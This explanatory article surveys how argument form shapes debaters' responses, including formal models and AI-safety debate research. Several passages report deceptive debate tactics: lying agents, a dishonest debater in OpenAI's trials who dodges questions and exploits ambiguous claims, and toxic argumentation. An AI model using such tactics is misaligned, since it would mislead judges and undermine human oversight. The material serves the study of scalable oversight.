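# How Argument Form Shapes Which Claims Debaters Accept, Refute or Ignore

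## What a debater can do with an opponent's claim

In a debate, people or computer programs defend competing answers to a question by giving reasons. Debate is a form of argumentation, which philosophers, linguists, legal scholars and computer scientists all study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines argumentation as producing and exchanging reasons to support claims or to defend and challenge positions, especially where people doubt or disagree.

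A debater can accept an opponent's claim, argue against it, or ignore it and talk about something else. Both the content of the claim and its form affect that choice. Form here means the reasons given for the claim, its wording, and what the rules require of the person who replies. AI researchers study these choices because language models now debate one another, sometimes to improve their own answers and sometimes to help a person or a weaker model assess an answer that is hard to check.

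### Claims, premises and responses

A claim is a statement that a debater puts forward as true. A premise is a claim offered as a reason for another claim, called the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* also uses the terms "premise" and "conclusion". Because a premise is itself a claim, an opponent can respond to it separately, and may reject it but still agree with the conclusion. A debater's position is the set of answers the debater holds on the questions in dispute.

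A debater accepts a claim by granting it. Refuting a claim here means arguing against it, even unsuccessfully, though everyday English often reserves the word for objections that succeed. A debater ignores a claim by giving no reply that addresses it, even if they write three paragraphs about something else.

An invented exchange illustrates all of these. A customer bought a kettle on 20 February 2024 from a shop that accepts returns for 14 days. She asks an AI system whether she can still return it on 6 March, and the system answers yes. Rosa and Karl debate whether that answer is correct.

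Rosa opens by saying that the answer is right. She argues that the shop allows 14 days and that 6 March is the fourteenth day after the purchase. She adds that the system has answered forty such questions this month without a mistake. Karl accepts the 14 days but points out that 2024 is a leap year, so 6 March is the fifteenth day and the answer is wrong. He adds that the shop never makes exceptions for late returns. Rosa replies, "I agree about the leap year, and 6 March is the fifteenth day after the purchase." She still defends the answer, arguing that under the manufacturer's guarantee the 14 days start at delivery. The kettle arrived on 22 February, which makes 6 March the thirteenth day. In the last turn, Karl says, "I disagree." He accepts that the kettle arrived on the 22nd, but says that the guarantee covers faults, not returns, and that only the shop's own terms settle the date.

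| Turn | Claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Rosa | The system's answer is correct | Karl refutes it |
| 1, Rosa | The shop takes goods back for 14 days | Karl accepts it |
| 1, Rosa | 6 March is the fourteenth day after the purchase | Karl refutes it |
| 1, Rosa | The system has made no mistake in forty such questions | Karl ignores it |
| 2, Karl | 2024 is a leap year | Rosa accepts it |
| 2, Karl | 6 March is the fifteenth day after the purchase | Rosa accepts it |
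| 2, Karl | The system's answer is wrong | Rosa refutes it |
| 2, Karl | The shop never makes exceptions for late returns | Rosa ignores it |
| 3, Rosa | Under the guarantee, the 14 days start at delivery | Karl refutes it |
| 3, Rosa | The kettle arrived on 22 February | Karl accepts it |
| 3, Rosa | 6 March is the thirteenth day after delivery | Karl ignores it |
| 4, Karl | The guarantee has no bearing on returns | No turn left to reply |
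| 4, Karl | Only the shop's own terms settle the date | No turn left to reply |

The exchange stops before Rosa can answer Karl's last two claims, so it would be unfair to say that she ignored them. Competitive debaters call an argument "dropped" if the other side had a chance to answer it and did not. By that standard the table contains three dropped claims, probably dropped for different reasons, though all three look the same in a transcript. Rosa has no need to discuss exceptions for late returns if the return is not late. Karl may think the forty earlier answers are irrelevant, and he has no answer to the count from 22 February, which is plain arithmetic.

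### Response, position and verdict

Suppose Rosa and Karl each write down privately, after every turn, whether they think the system's answer is correct. Rosa writes "correct" every time. In her second turn she sincerely says "I agree" and gives up one of her premises, but she doesn't change her judgment of the answer because she has found another argument for the same conclusion.

Karl does the reverse. While writing his last turn, he looks up the shop's terms to check his point and finds that the shop counts the 14 days from delivery, so the return is in time. He writes "correct" on his private sheet but does not mention it. His "I disagree" is still sincere, because he is disagreeing about the guarantee.

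A judge who reads only the exchange sees a leap day defeat Rosa's first argument and Karl's objection defeat Rosa's second, so she rules that the system's answer is wrong, even though both debaters now think it is right. The response a debater expresses, the change in the debater's own position and the judge's verdict can therefore differ, and a study that measures one of them has not measured the others.

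*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured responses and positions separately in debates among language models on 50 survey questions about political and social issues. At each turn, a model replied to another model's message, labelled how far it agreed with that message (strongly agree, leaning agree, leaning disagree or strongly disagree), and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other models saw only the reply.

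When one model pushed back with "leaning disagree" and the other replied "strongly agree", the second model still kept its own answer in 9 of 20 cases if the two came from different developers. If they came from the same developer, it switched every time, though Qian had fewer than 20 cases each for pairs of two copies of one model and pairs of two different models. Models that replied to pushback with "leaning disagree" switched in only 1.8 to 3.1% of cases. So language models do sometimes voice disagreement while changing their answer, as Karl did, but this is rare. Voicing agreement while keeping their answer, as Rosa did, is common in at least some pairings.

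Part of the gap arises because the label describes agreement with the other model's message. In one exchange, both models completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been instructed to stress-test every position, attacked two of the reasons given by a model called Inkling, but labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared the conclusion. Inkling largely accepted the corrections, labelled its own reply "leaning agree", kept its answer and rewrote its reasons to concede one point. A single label for a whole message can cover several acceptances and refutations, which is a reason to label each claim separately, as in the table above. Qian also warns against reading the recorded answers as lasting beliefs, because they are what a model answers in a given context.

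The judge can introduce further error when interpreting a debater's response. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judges that treat a critic's disagreement as a claim to verify from judges that treat it as testimony to summarise. The judge in the kettle case did the latter. If she had checked Karl's last point against the shop's terms, she would have ruled the other way.

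### Peer debate, judged debate and consultancy

"Debate" can refer to two arrangements that have little in common beyond the exchange of arguments. In a peer debate, participants revise their own answers without an outside judge, and the result is their final answer, often chosen by vote. In a judged debate, two debaters argue before a judge, who picks the answer. Whether debaters change their minds matters a great deal in a peer debate but may not matter at all in a judged one.

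To isolate what an opponent adds, researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer before the judge. The comparison depends heavily on who chooses the answer. Some experiments give debaters an assigned side, which they must defend whether or not they agree with it. If Karl were assigned the side "incorrect", he would have to keep disagreeing whatever he found in the shop's terms, so his words wouldn't show what he thought. Elasky and colleagues argue that consultancy can also look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. They therefore let one model propose and defend its own solution while a critic freely agrees or disagrees, and compare this with "open consultancy", which has the same proposer but no critic.

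*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced judged debate to AI safety research as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check unaided. Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies can expect its opponent to expose it, and honesty becomes the best strategy. The judge need not know the subject in advance. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies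 that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess.

Here "refute" has its stronger sense, since a failed objection to a lie would not help. Irving and colleagues presented the claim as a hypothesis, and whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restated it as the assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. The paper questioned whether this holds for statements that are not easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Later work has added recursive versions of the game and proved results about them, and trials with judges have had mixed results.

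The kettle exchange suggests a third difficulty. Karl needed only one fact to refute Rosa's false count, as the claim predicts. But he refuted her false premise about the guarantee just as easily, and the answer she was using it to defend was true. A judge can easily mistake the refutation of a bad reason for proof that the answer is wrong.

### Inference, presentation and rules

The form of an argument can influence the response at three levels: the inference, the presentation and the rules of the debate. The inference is the step from premises to conclusion, including whose premises they are. The presentation is how the debater delivers that step, including the evidence cited, the hedging, the length and any fallacies. The rules determine who defends which side, who speaks when, and what a debater must answer.

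Argumentation theorists make a similar division. Manfred Kraus credits Joseph Wenzel with separating three perspectives in the 1980s. The logical perspective treats argument as a product, the dialectical as a procedure and the rhetorical as a process. These correspond roughly to inference, rules and presentation. Johnson's *Revisiting the Logical/Dialectical/Rhetorical Triumvirate* (2009) questions whether the scheme and its foundation are sound. But studying responses only requires that an experimenter can vary the levels separately, at least in part.

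In a deductively valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Rosa's opening argument is deductive: if the shop allows 14 days from purchase and 6 March is the fourteenth, the return is in time. To deny that conclusion consistently, Karl has to dispute at least one premise. Rosa's appeal to the forty earlier answers is inductive, so it makes the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. Karl could have accepted it in full and still held that the answer was wrong, so he loses little by ignoring it.

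It also matters who accepts an argument's premises. Following Aristotle, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes dialectical arguments, which use plausible or acceptable premises to convince an opponent, from rhetorical arguments, which start from what an audience already accepts. In a judged debate, the opponent and the audience are different people, so they may accept different premises. Irving and colleagues worried that both debaters might agree on a premise that the human judge does not believe.

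Hedging a claim changes what an opponent has to show to refute it. If Rosa had said that 6 March was "probably" the fourteenth day, Karl's correction would have weakened her case less. For arguments built from many weak pieces of evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point and letting opponents attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

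Fallacies are arguments that seem legitimate but are not, and they are hard to classify as purely a matter of inference or of presentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few are errors of formal logic and that many have reasonable counterparts. For example, a personal attack that is a fallacy in one debate may be fair criticism in another, where the target is an expert witness with a financial interest. An opponent may therefore miss a fallacy. Even an opponent who spots it may be harmed by it, because on some recent accounts a fallacy can be aimed at a third party who does not know the details of the dispute.

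Whether a reply wins can depend on the rules of the debate. In competitive debate, Karl would be penalized for saying nothing about the forty earlier answers, because debaters are expected to answer all of their opponent's arguments. He would not be penalized in the game of Irving and colleagues, where showing one flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win. That game also treats switching arguments as an admission of defeat, because it assumes that fully trained agents use their best argument first. Under a strict reading of this rule, Rosa loses in turn 3, when she switches from the date of purchase to the date of delivery, even though the system's answer is right.

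The rules of a debate can make silence count as acceptance. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel of it to a judge who cannot see the picture. If one player falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can win by revealing it, so a player who does not reveal it has in effect admitted that the claim is true. In most debates nobody can infer this from silence, because no easy and decisive reply is available.

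Another experiment used programs instead of people to measure the effect of making a liar commit to a claim in advance. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge. When the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of games. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the honest program won 74.4%.

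### What models, transcripts and experiments can show

Formal models are one of three kinds of evidence on how form shapes responses, and each kind supports different conclusions. A proof can establish what a debate will settle if debaters play optimally and the judge is a reliable algorithm, but not that people or language models behave that way. Irving and colleagues called their mathematical results "analogies only".

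Transcripts of real debates can show how a claim's form is associated with whether opponents reply to it. But the association may not be causal, because debaters choose both their arguments and their replies. If opponents often ignore hedged claims, the hedging may be the reason, or speakers may mainly hedge the claims that matter least. The same limit applies to the link Qian found between strong agreement and switching, because the models chose their own labels.

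Researchers can identify a cause by experiment because they decide who receives which form of argument. Qian assigned a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction to each turn before the models wrote anything, so a difference in labels between friendly and hostile turns is an effect of the instruction. This finding is limited to five models, English-language questions and one wording per instruction. Experiments with people have a similar limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that good arguments persuade people in the laboratory, but adds that outside it, the topic, how entrenched a belief is, and how much the parties trust one another affect whether an argument works.

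## Formal models: which arguments force a change of position

A valid argument rules out accepting all its premises while rejecting its conclusion. A debater who does so has to change at least one of these beliefs, and anyone else can keep their position. The philosopher Gregor Betz built a model of debate on this idea and, in *Debate Dynamics* (2013), used simulated debaters to study whether arguing helps opponents overcome disagreement and brings them closer to the truth. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, García and colleagues (2025) adapted the model to debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds, and asked which arguments such debaters would choose to make.

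### How an argument removes a position

A debate in this model concerns a fixed list of propositions. A position assigns "true" or "false" to each of them, so three propositions give 2³ = 8 positions. One of the eight is the truth, though neither debater knows which. An argument removes every position that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A debater who holds one of those positions moves to the remaining position that differs from it on the fewest propositions. If several are tied, the debater picks one of them at random.

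Suppose p, q and r are all true. Red believes p and q but denies r, while Blue believes only p and denies q and r. The table shows how two possible arguments affect the eight positions.

| p, q, r | True beliefs | Which argument removes it |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true (the truth) | 3 | Neither |
| true, true, false (Red) | 2 | Neither |
| true, false, true | 2 | Both |
| true, false, false (Blue) | 1 | "p, so q" |
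| false, true, true | 2 | Neither |
| false, true, false | 1 | Neither |
| false, false, true | 1 | "r, so q" |
| false, false, false | 0 | Neither |

Suppose p and q are both true, and Blue accepts p but rejects q. If Red makes the valid argument "p, so q", Blue has to change position. Blue can accept q, which gives two true beliefs, or give up p, which gives none. Either option takes a single change, so Blue in effect chooses at random, and is as likely to end up further from the truth as closer to it.

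Red could argue "r, so q" instead. The conclusion is the same and the premise is also true, but Blue rejects r, and the argument doesn't show what follows if r is false. Blue can therefore ignore it and keep the same position. To change that position, Red needs premises that Blue already accepts.

Ignoring an argument can still leave Blue with worse options later. In the simulations every argument has two premises, so with three propositions each argument removes exactly one position. "p and not-r, so q" removes only Blue's position. Blue can then choose from three neighbouring positions, with two, two and zero true beliefs, an average of 4/3. If Red had already argued "p and r, so q", Blue could have ignored it, since Blue denies r. But that argument would have removed one of the two better neighbours, lowering the average to 1.

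The model leaves out how an argument is presented. "p and r, so q" and "p and not-q, so not-r" remove the same position, so Handfield and colleagues count them as one argument. Three propositions allow eight distinct arguments. The basic model excludes the one that would remove the truth, which leaves the debaters seven between them.

### Sixteen ways to choose premises and conclusions

Betz gave his debaters four strategies, which Kopecky (2025) also uses in *Polarisation, diversity, and dialectical structures*. A debater who "fortifies" argues from their own beliefs to another of their own beliefs. One who "converts" argues from premises the opponent accepts to a conclusion the speaker accepts. "Attack" and "undercut" both aim at a conclusion the opponent does not accept, but "attack" uses the speaker's premises and "undercut" uses the opponent's. In Kopecky's simulations, groups polarised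 when agents argued only from their own point of view, most of all when they fortified, and depolarised when agents took account of what others believed.

Handfield and colleagues set out the options more systematically, using four rules. S+ allows only statements the speaker believes, and S- requires at least one the speaker disbelieves. O+ and O- are the same rules applied to the opponent's beliefs. A strategy combines one rule for the premises with one for the conclusion, which gives sixteen strategies. A debater who uses O+O-, for example, argues from what the opponent believes to something the opponent disbelieves. A seventeenth option, Exit, ends the debate before anyone has argued.

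| Group | Strategies | What the arguments can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | S+S-, O+O- | Each argument removes the speaker's position (S+S-) or the opponent's (O+O-) |
| Conservative | S+S+, S-S-, S-S+, O+O+, O-O-, O-O+ | One debater is always safe: the speaker with the S strategies, the opponent with the O strategies |
| Compromising | S+O+, S+O-, S-O-, O+S+, O+S-, O-S- | An argument may move at least one debater, depending on where the two disagree |
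| Refusenik | S-O+, O-S+, Exit | No one ever has to move |

One argument can fit several strategies. When Red, the speaker, argues "p, so q", the argument fits O+O- because Blue, the opponent, accepts p and denies q. It also fits S+S+ because Red believes both. Red's "r, so q" fits O-S+, a refusenik strategy. Arguments of this type can never change either debater's position, because the opponent rejects a premise and the speaker already accepts the conclusion. In a transcript, though, Red would not appear to be refusing to engage, since Red gives a reason for a disputed claim.

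Pairs with at least one bold debater tend to reach the most accurate beliefs. Pairs of conservative debaters and pairs of refuseniks do much worse. Some pairs using compromising strategies agree quickly, while others disagree for a long time.

In S+S-, the debater argues from their own beliefs against another of their own beliefs. People do this when they check their views for contradictions, and it makes sense given what debaters want in this model, even though it looks perverse.

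### Why debaters avoid useful arguments

Each debater's payoff is u = w·v - d, where v is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a proposition, and w is how much they care about truth. A debater with w = 3 would accept up to three changes of mind for one more true belief.

If the debate ends after one two-premise argument against Blue's position, Blue's average payoff is 4w/3 - 1. Without the argument, Blue's payoff would have been w, from one true belief and no changes, so the argument benefits Blue only if w is above 3.

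Red is worse off under the same treatment. "p and q, so r" removes Red's position, and the three neighbouring positions have three, one and one true beliefs, an average of 5/3, compared with the two Red started with. So a valid argument with a true conclusion forces Red to change position and, on average, makes Red less accurate, however much Red cares about the truth. If all other positions are still tenable, the average gain across the seven false positions is only one-seventh of a true belief. Handfield and colleagues argue more generally that a debater forced out of a position can't tell which of the remaining ones is closest to the truth, so some obstinacy is rational.

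Longer debates favour refutation more, because removing a false position makes later moves more reliable. But a debater benefits from a removal no matter who made the argument, which creates an incentive to leave refutation to the other side. Handfield and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither debater gains by switching alone. They call a situation a cooperative dilemma if a cooperative strategy would give the debaters the highest average payoff, but a less cooperative strategy is part of an equilibrium with a lower average payoff. The table gives their examples for debates that have a 0.8 chance of continuing after each turn, or four turns on average.

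| w | Pairs with the highest average payoff | Equilibrium, besides both choosing Exit | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | S-O- with S-O-, or O-S- with O-S- | Exit with S+S+ | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3.5 | S-O- with O+O-, or O-S- with S+S- | S+S- with S+O+ | Stag hunt; snowdrift |
| 4.5 | O+O- with O+S+, or S+S- with S+O+ | S+S- with S+O+ | Snowdrift |
| 9.5 | O+O- with O+O-, or S+S- with S+S- | S+S- with S+S- | None |

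Both debaters choosing Exit is always an equilibrium, because once one has left, the other's actions have no effect. When both exit, they keep their random starting beliefs, half of which are true on average.

At w = 2.5, the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by arguing from their own beliefs to their own beliefs than by using S-O-, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both used S-O-. At w = 3.5, they face a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other debater cooperates too.

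In the snowdrift cases, each debater wants someone to do the refuting but would prefer the other to do it. One keeps refuting their own position with S+S-. The other plays S+O+, which can change the speaker's position only if the two disagree about the conclusion, and benefits when their partner eliminates false positions. At 4.5, this arrangement also gives one of the highest combined payoffs. But if no one makes errors, two debaters who both use S+S- end up with the most accurate beliefs at almost every debate length.

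This is nearly the reverse of the game Irving and colleagues proposed, where an agent wins by refuting its opponent. In Handfield and colleagues' model, nobody gains from changing the opponent's mind for its own sake, so a debater who cares a lot about truth attacks their own position. A debater with an assigned side could not do that openly.

### When caring more about truth makes things worse

Handfield and colleagues found that raising w can reduce the debaters' collective accuracy in a narrow range between refusing to debate and debating productively. The only equilibrium in fixed strategies there is for both debaters to choose Exit. In any other equilibrium the debaters randomise, as players do in rock, paper, scissors. Each must randomise so that the other has no preference among the strategies they are mixing.

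A simplified calculation shows how wanting the truth more can backfire for Blue. Suppose that engaging makes Blue change its mind once, which lowers its payoff by 1. Engaging also gives Blue a true belief, worth w, but only if Red plays a helpful strategy, which Red does with probability x. Declining to engage gives Blue zero. Blue is indifferent when wx - 1 = 0, so x = 1/w. Red then has to help half the time if w is 2, but only a quarter of the time if w is 4. In equilibrium, Red therefore helps less when Blue values the truth more, even if Red feels no spite.

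Accuracy drops whether Handfield and colleagues assume that debaters settle on the equilibrium that is best for truth or on the one with the highest total payoff. But this result depends on debaters matching their odds precisely to each other's preferences, which would be surprising in an ordinary argument. It is better treated as evidence that good motives don't guarantee a good debate than as a prediction about any particular debate.

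Errors have a larger effect. In an extended version of the model, debaters sometimes make invalid arguments that remove the true position, such as "p and q, so not-r" in the example. A parameter α controls how often this happens. When a debater has both valid and invalid arguments available, each invalid one has weight α and each valid one has weight 1. When only invalid arguments are available, the debater uses one with probability α and otherwise passes. Removed positions never come back, so after such an error no one can hold more than two true beliefs out of three.

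Long debates between two users of S+S- suffer badly from this. A debater who has reached the truth has no valid way to refute their own position, so they pass if α is zero. If α is above zero, they will eventually argue themselves out of the truth unless the debate ends first. Pairs that reach a stalemate do better because they stop adding errors. As errors become more common, debaters in equilibrium use more conservative and compromising strategies, and in much of the parameter range they choose Exit. A debater who stops replying may therefore be obstinate, or may reasonably expect further argument to do more harm than good.

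### Attacks, counterattacks and the labels in, out and undecided

Debaters in this model cannot object to an argument. When Red argues "p, so q", Blue can change position but cannot reply that the inference is bad. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a theory centered on replies. Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, with no information about their premises or wording.

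In *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, Caminada (2008) explains how to evaluate a framework by giving each argument one of three labels. An argument is in, meaning accepted, if and only if all its attackers are out. It is out, meaning rejected, if and only if at least one attacker is in. Otherwise it is undecided.

Suppose argument B attacks argument C and nothing attacks B. Then B is in and C is out. If we add an argument A that attacks B, and nothing attacks A, then A is in and B is out. C is back in because its only attacker is out. Caminada calls this reinstatement.

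The last three turns of the kettle debate have this structure. C is Karl's argument that the return is late because 6 March is the fifteenth day after the purchase. B is Rosa's reply that under the guarantee the days count from delivery. A is Karl's objection that the guarantee covers faults, not returns. The labelling rules put C back in, so the system wrongly concludes that the return is late, as the judge did. The rules worked correctly, but the framework lacked an argument because Karl did not reveal that the shop itself counts from delivery. That argument would have attacked C. Since nothing attacks it, it would have been in and C would have been out.

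The label "undecided" applies when attacks form a loop. Suppose Bert calls Ernie unreliable, Ernie calls Elmo unreliable and Elmo calls Bert unreliable. Accepting Bert's claim means rejecting Ernie's, which means accepting Elmo's, which means rejecting Bert's. All three claims have to stay undecided because there is no consistent way to accept or reject them.

Two arguments that attack each other leave more choice. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. One can accept either argument and reject the other, or leave both undecided. But one can't leave an argument undecided just to ignore it. By definition, an argument with no attackers must be accepted, and any argument it attacks must be rejected.

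In Dung's theory, an attack is unanswered only if no argument in the framework answers it. A discussion game described by Caminada illustrates this. A proponent puts forward an argument, and the two sides take turns attacking each other's latest move. The proponent may not repeat a move, and whoever makes the last possible move wins. To show that the argument has to be accepted, the proponent needs a strategy that wins against every reply the opponent could make, not just a win in one discussion. An attack that goes unanswered in a debate transcript, however, may just be one that the other debater had no time for. A judge who treats every dropped argument as established is therefore assuming that the debaters would have produced every good answer. Whether language models rank arguments in the same way as these rules is an empirical question.

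Dung's frameworks also cannot represent support. Rosa's claim about forty earlier correct answers is labelled "in" because Karl never attacked it, but it attacks nothing and so affects no other label. Kopecky objects that people use arguments to support other arguments, and that support cannot be reduced to attack. The framework he uses records both attack and support, along with each argument's premises and conclusion.

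### When silence commits a speaker

Dialogue models track each speaker's commitments as well as which arguments stand. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) introduced the commitment store, a running record of the statements each participant is bound by, whether or not they believe them. In one of his systems, a statement commits the listener as well as the speaker unless the listener uses the next move to deny it, ask for reasons or declare no commitment.

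Karl ignored Rosa's claim that 6 March is the thirteenth day after delivery, so under that rule he would have become committed to it. This would not have harmed his case at first. But if Rosa had then produced the shop's terms, he would have had to withdraw that commitment before he could dispute the count.

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe separate asserting a claim from conceding it. A participant who asserts a claim takes on a burden of proof and has to defend it if challenged. A participant who concedes a claim lets the other side use it as a premise but does not have to defend it. Conceding requires making a move, so silence does not count as a concession.

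Dialogue models also differ from Dung's frameworks in how they treat the burden of proof. In a dialogue model, asking "Why should I believe that?" can be enough to make the speaker give reasons. Dung's frameworks allow only arguments to attack arguments, so a request for reasons alone doesn't affect which arguments are accepted.

None of these records shows what a debater believes. Hamblin recorded debaters' commitments, which need not match their beliefs. Handfield and colleagues do model beliefs, but they leave out what debaters say about each other's claims.

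### How much depends on the assumptions

Handfield and colleagues use classical logic, in which a removed position stays removed whatever anyone argues later. Many everyday arguments don't work like that. In one of Caminada's examples, Ralph goes fishing on Sundays but visits his parents on Mother's Day. Read as classical rules, "it is Sunday, so Ralph goes fishing" and "it is Mother's Day, so Ralph does not go fishing" together remove every position in which it is both Sunday and Mother's Day. But Mother's Day falls on a Sunday, so they remove the true position too. The model would then treat one of these two sensible arguments as an error. It fits debates about proofs and calculations much better than debates about rules with exceptions, where Dung's reinstatement is more useful.

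Kopecky defends a broader use of the model because many ordinary arguments become deductively valid once someone states their hidden premises, for instance that similar cases will turn out alike. A debater can then reject the hidden premise and keep their position. Stating the hidden premises lets the model represent the dispute as a disagreement over a premise instead of an inference, but someone must write out all the exceptions in advance.

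The propositions in the model are logically independent, but the claims in real debates often aren't. "6 March is the fourteenth day" and "6 March is the fifteenth day" cannot both be true of the same starting date, yet a model with independent propositions would allow a debater to accept both. The model's debaters also start from random positions, so each begins with a 50% chance of being right about any proposition. A debater like Red, who already has two of three propositions right, loses accuracy on average from a single refutation, so well-informed debaters have less to gain from a short debate than the model's average debater.

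Minimal revision is easier to defend as a general policy than as a description of particular choices. Kopecky argues that earlier arguments led a debater to their present position and later ones will constrain it further, so a large jump would give the latest argument too much influence. But the rule considers only how many beliefs change, so Blue chooses at random between giving up p and accepting q, even if p is a date printed on a receipt and q contradicts only a guess. Real debaters would not do that, and an opponent who wants Blue to accept q would benefit from establishing p first.

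In one of Kopecky's versions, debaters may suspend judgment on a proposition, but anyone who accepts all of an argument's premises must accept its conclusion. Blue could then also answer "p, so q" by suspending judgment on p, which would take just one change and let Blue keep rejecting q.

Handfield and colleagues also leave out any stake debaters have in which answer prevails. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated groups whose members' interests conflict. They compared "advocates", who argue for what they think benefits them, with more polite "diplomats". When members' initial perceptions were accurate, diplomats were more likely to reach consensus, even though members would have wanted different things with full information. When those perceptions were inaccurate, advocates converged and diplomats ended in disagreement. So polite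 argument does not reliably produce agreement, and a group that agrees may still have misunderstood the issue.

Leaving out the audience matters most for judged debates. An argument that leaves Blue's position untouched can still persuade a judge who accepts r, so Blue can no longer safely ignore "r, so q". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that the winner is easy to identify when the debate is about the solution to a system of equations. In debates about restaurants or immigration policy, however, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

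Debaters can also damage an opponent's argument in the judge's eyes without answering it. *Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) models both constructive argumentation, which adds to the information in the opponent's arguments, and toxic argumentation, which reduces what the audience can learn from them, for example by suggesting that the opponent is not worth listening to. The paper finds that in zero-sum debates, where one debater's gain is the other's loss, constructive argumentation reveals the truth and toxic argumentation reveals nothing. The game of Irving and colleagues is also zero-sum, so if this result carries over, whether that game reveals the truth depends largely on whether its rules can stop debaters from casting doubt on arguments they have not answered.

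## Formal models: debate rules that choose the disputed claim

Debate rules can stop debaters from casting vague doubt on an argument by making them name the claim they dispute. In a recursive debate, one side splits its answer into smaller claims, the other side contests one of them, and the first side then splits that claim. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check directly, and the result of that check decides the debate.

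### One path through an argument

Suppose a ledger contains the entries 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8, which add up to 36. Alice says they add up to 37, and Bob disputes this before a judge who has no time to read the ledger.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice splits it into | Bob contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight entries add up to 37 | First four: 17; last four: 20 | Last four: 20 |
| 2 | The last four add up to 20 | Fifth and sixth: 10; seventh and eighth: 10 | Seventh and eighth: 10 |
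| 3 | The seventh and eighth add up to 10 | Seventh: 1; eighth: 9 | Eighth: 9 |

The judge looks up the eighth entry, finds an 8 and rules against Alice. The judge must also check in each round that Alice's two numbers add up to the disputed total. Otherwise Alice could split 37 into 17 and 19, both of which are correct.

Alice made seven claims, including the total. Bob contested four of them and did not contest the other three: that the first four entries add up to 17, that the fifth and sixth add up to 10, and that the seventh is 1. All three are true, but the debate doesn't establish that. If Alice had claimed a total of 39 and split it into 19 and 20, Bob could have followed the same path to the eighth entry, and the false 19 would have gone unchallenged. Bob's silence about a claim means very little here, because the rules allow him only one objection per round.

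A true answer can also lose because of a false reason, as in the kettle debate. If Alice correctly said 36 but wrongly split it into 18 and 18, Bob would win by contesting either half.

The longer the ledger, the more work the judge avoids. Each round halves the disputed part, so a ledger of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, and the judge still looks up only one entry. Irving and colleagues showed that debate with optimal play lets a judge with far less computing power settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, for instance), however long the solution takes.

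But to play optimally, Bob must know in every round which part contains the error. With eight entries, he can find this out by adding up a few numbers. If he contested claims at random, he would reach the incorrect entry in one debate out of eight, and with a million entries, in about one out of a million.

### Evasion, ambiguity and cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for AI systems. They took questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

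Free-text debates did not work reliably, even with smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same if the iceberg's density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Honest debaters also seemed to do worse when they spent their time attacking a misleading account of the problem instead of presenting their own.

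Barnes and colleagues therefore wrote rules that made objections harder to ignore. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's argument. Debaters must either concede each objection they receive, which makes it part of their own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

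Under the rules, if a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should also assume that those objections were probably valid and that nobody failed to raise an obvious one. This assumption is reasonable only if the debaters would have spotted an obvious objection and had an incentive to raise it.

Recursion made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest debater. In the ledger, Alice could claim a total of 40 by saying that the entries up to the fifth sum to 21 and the rest sum to 19. The first claim is true if "up to the fifth" includes the fifth entry, and the second is true if it doesn't. Whichever claim Bob contests, Alice can choose the reading that makes it true.

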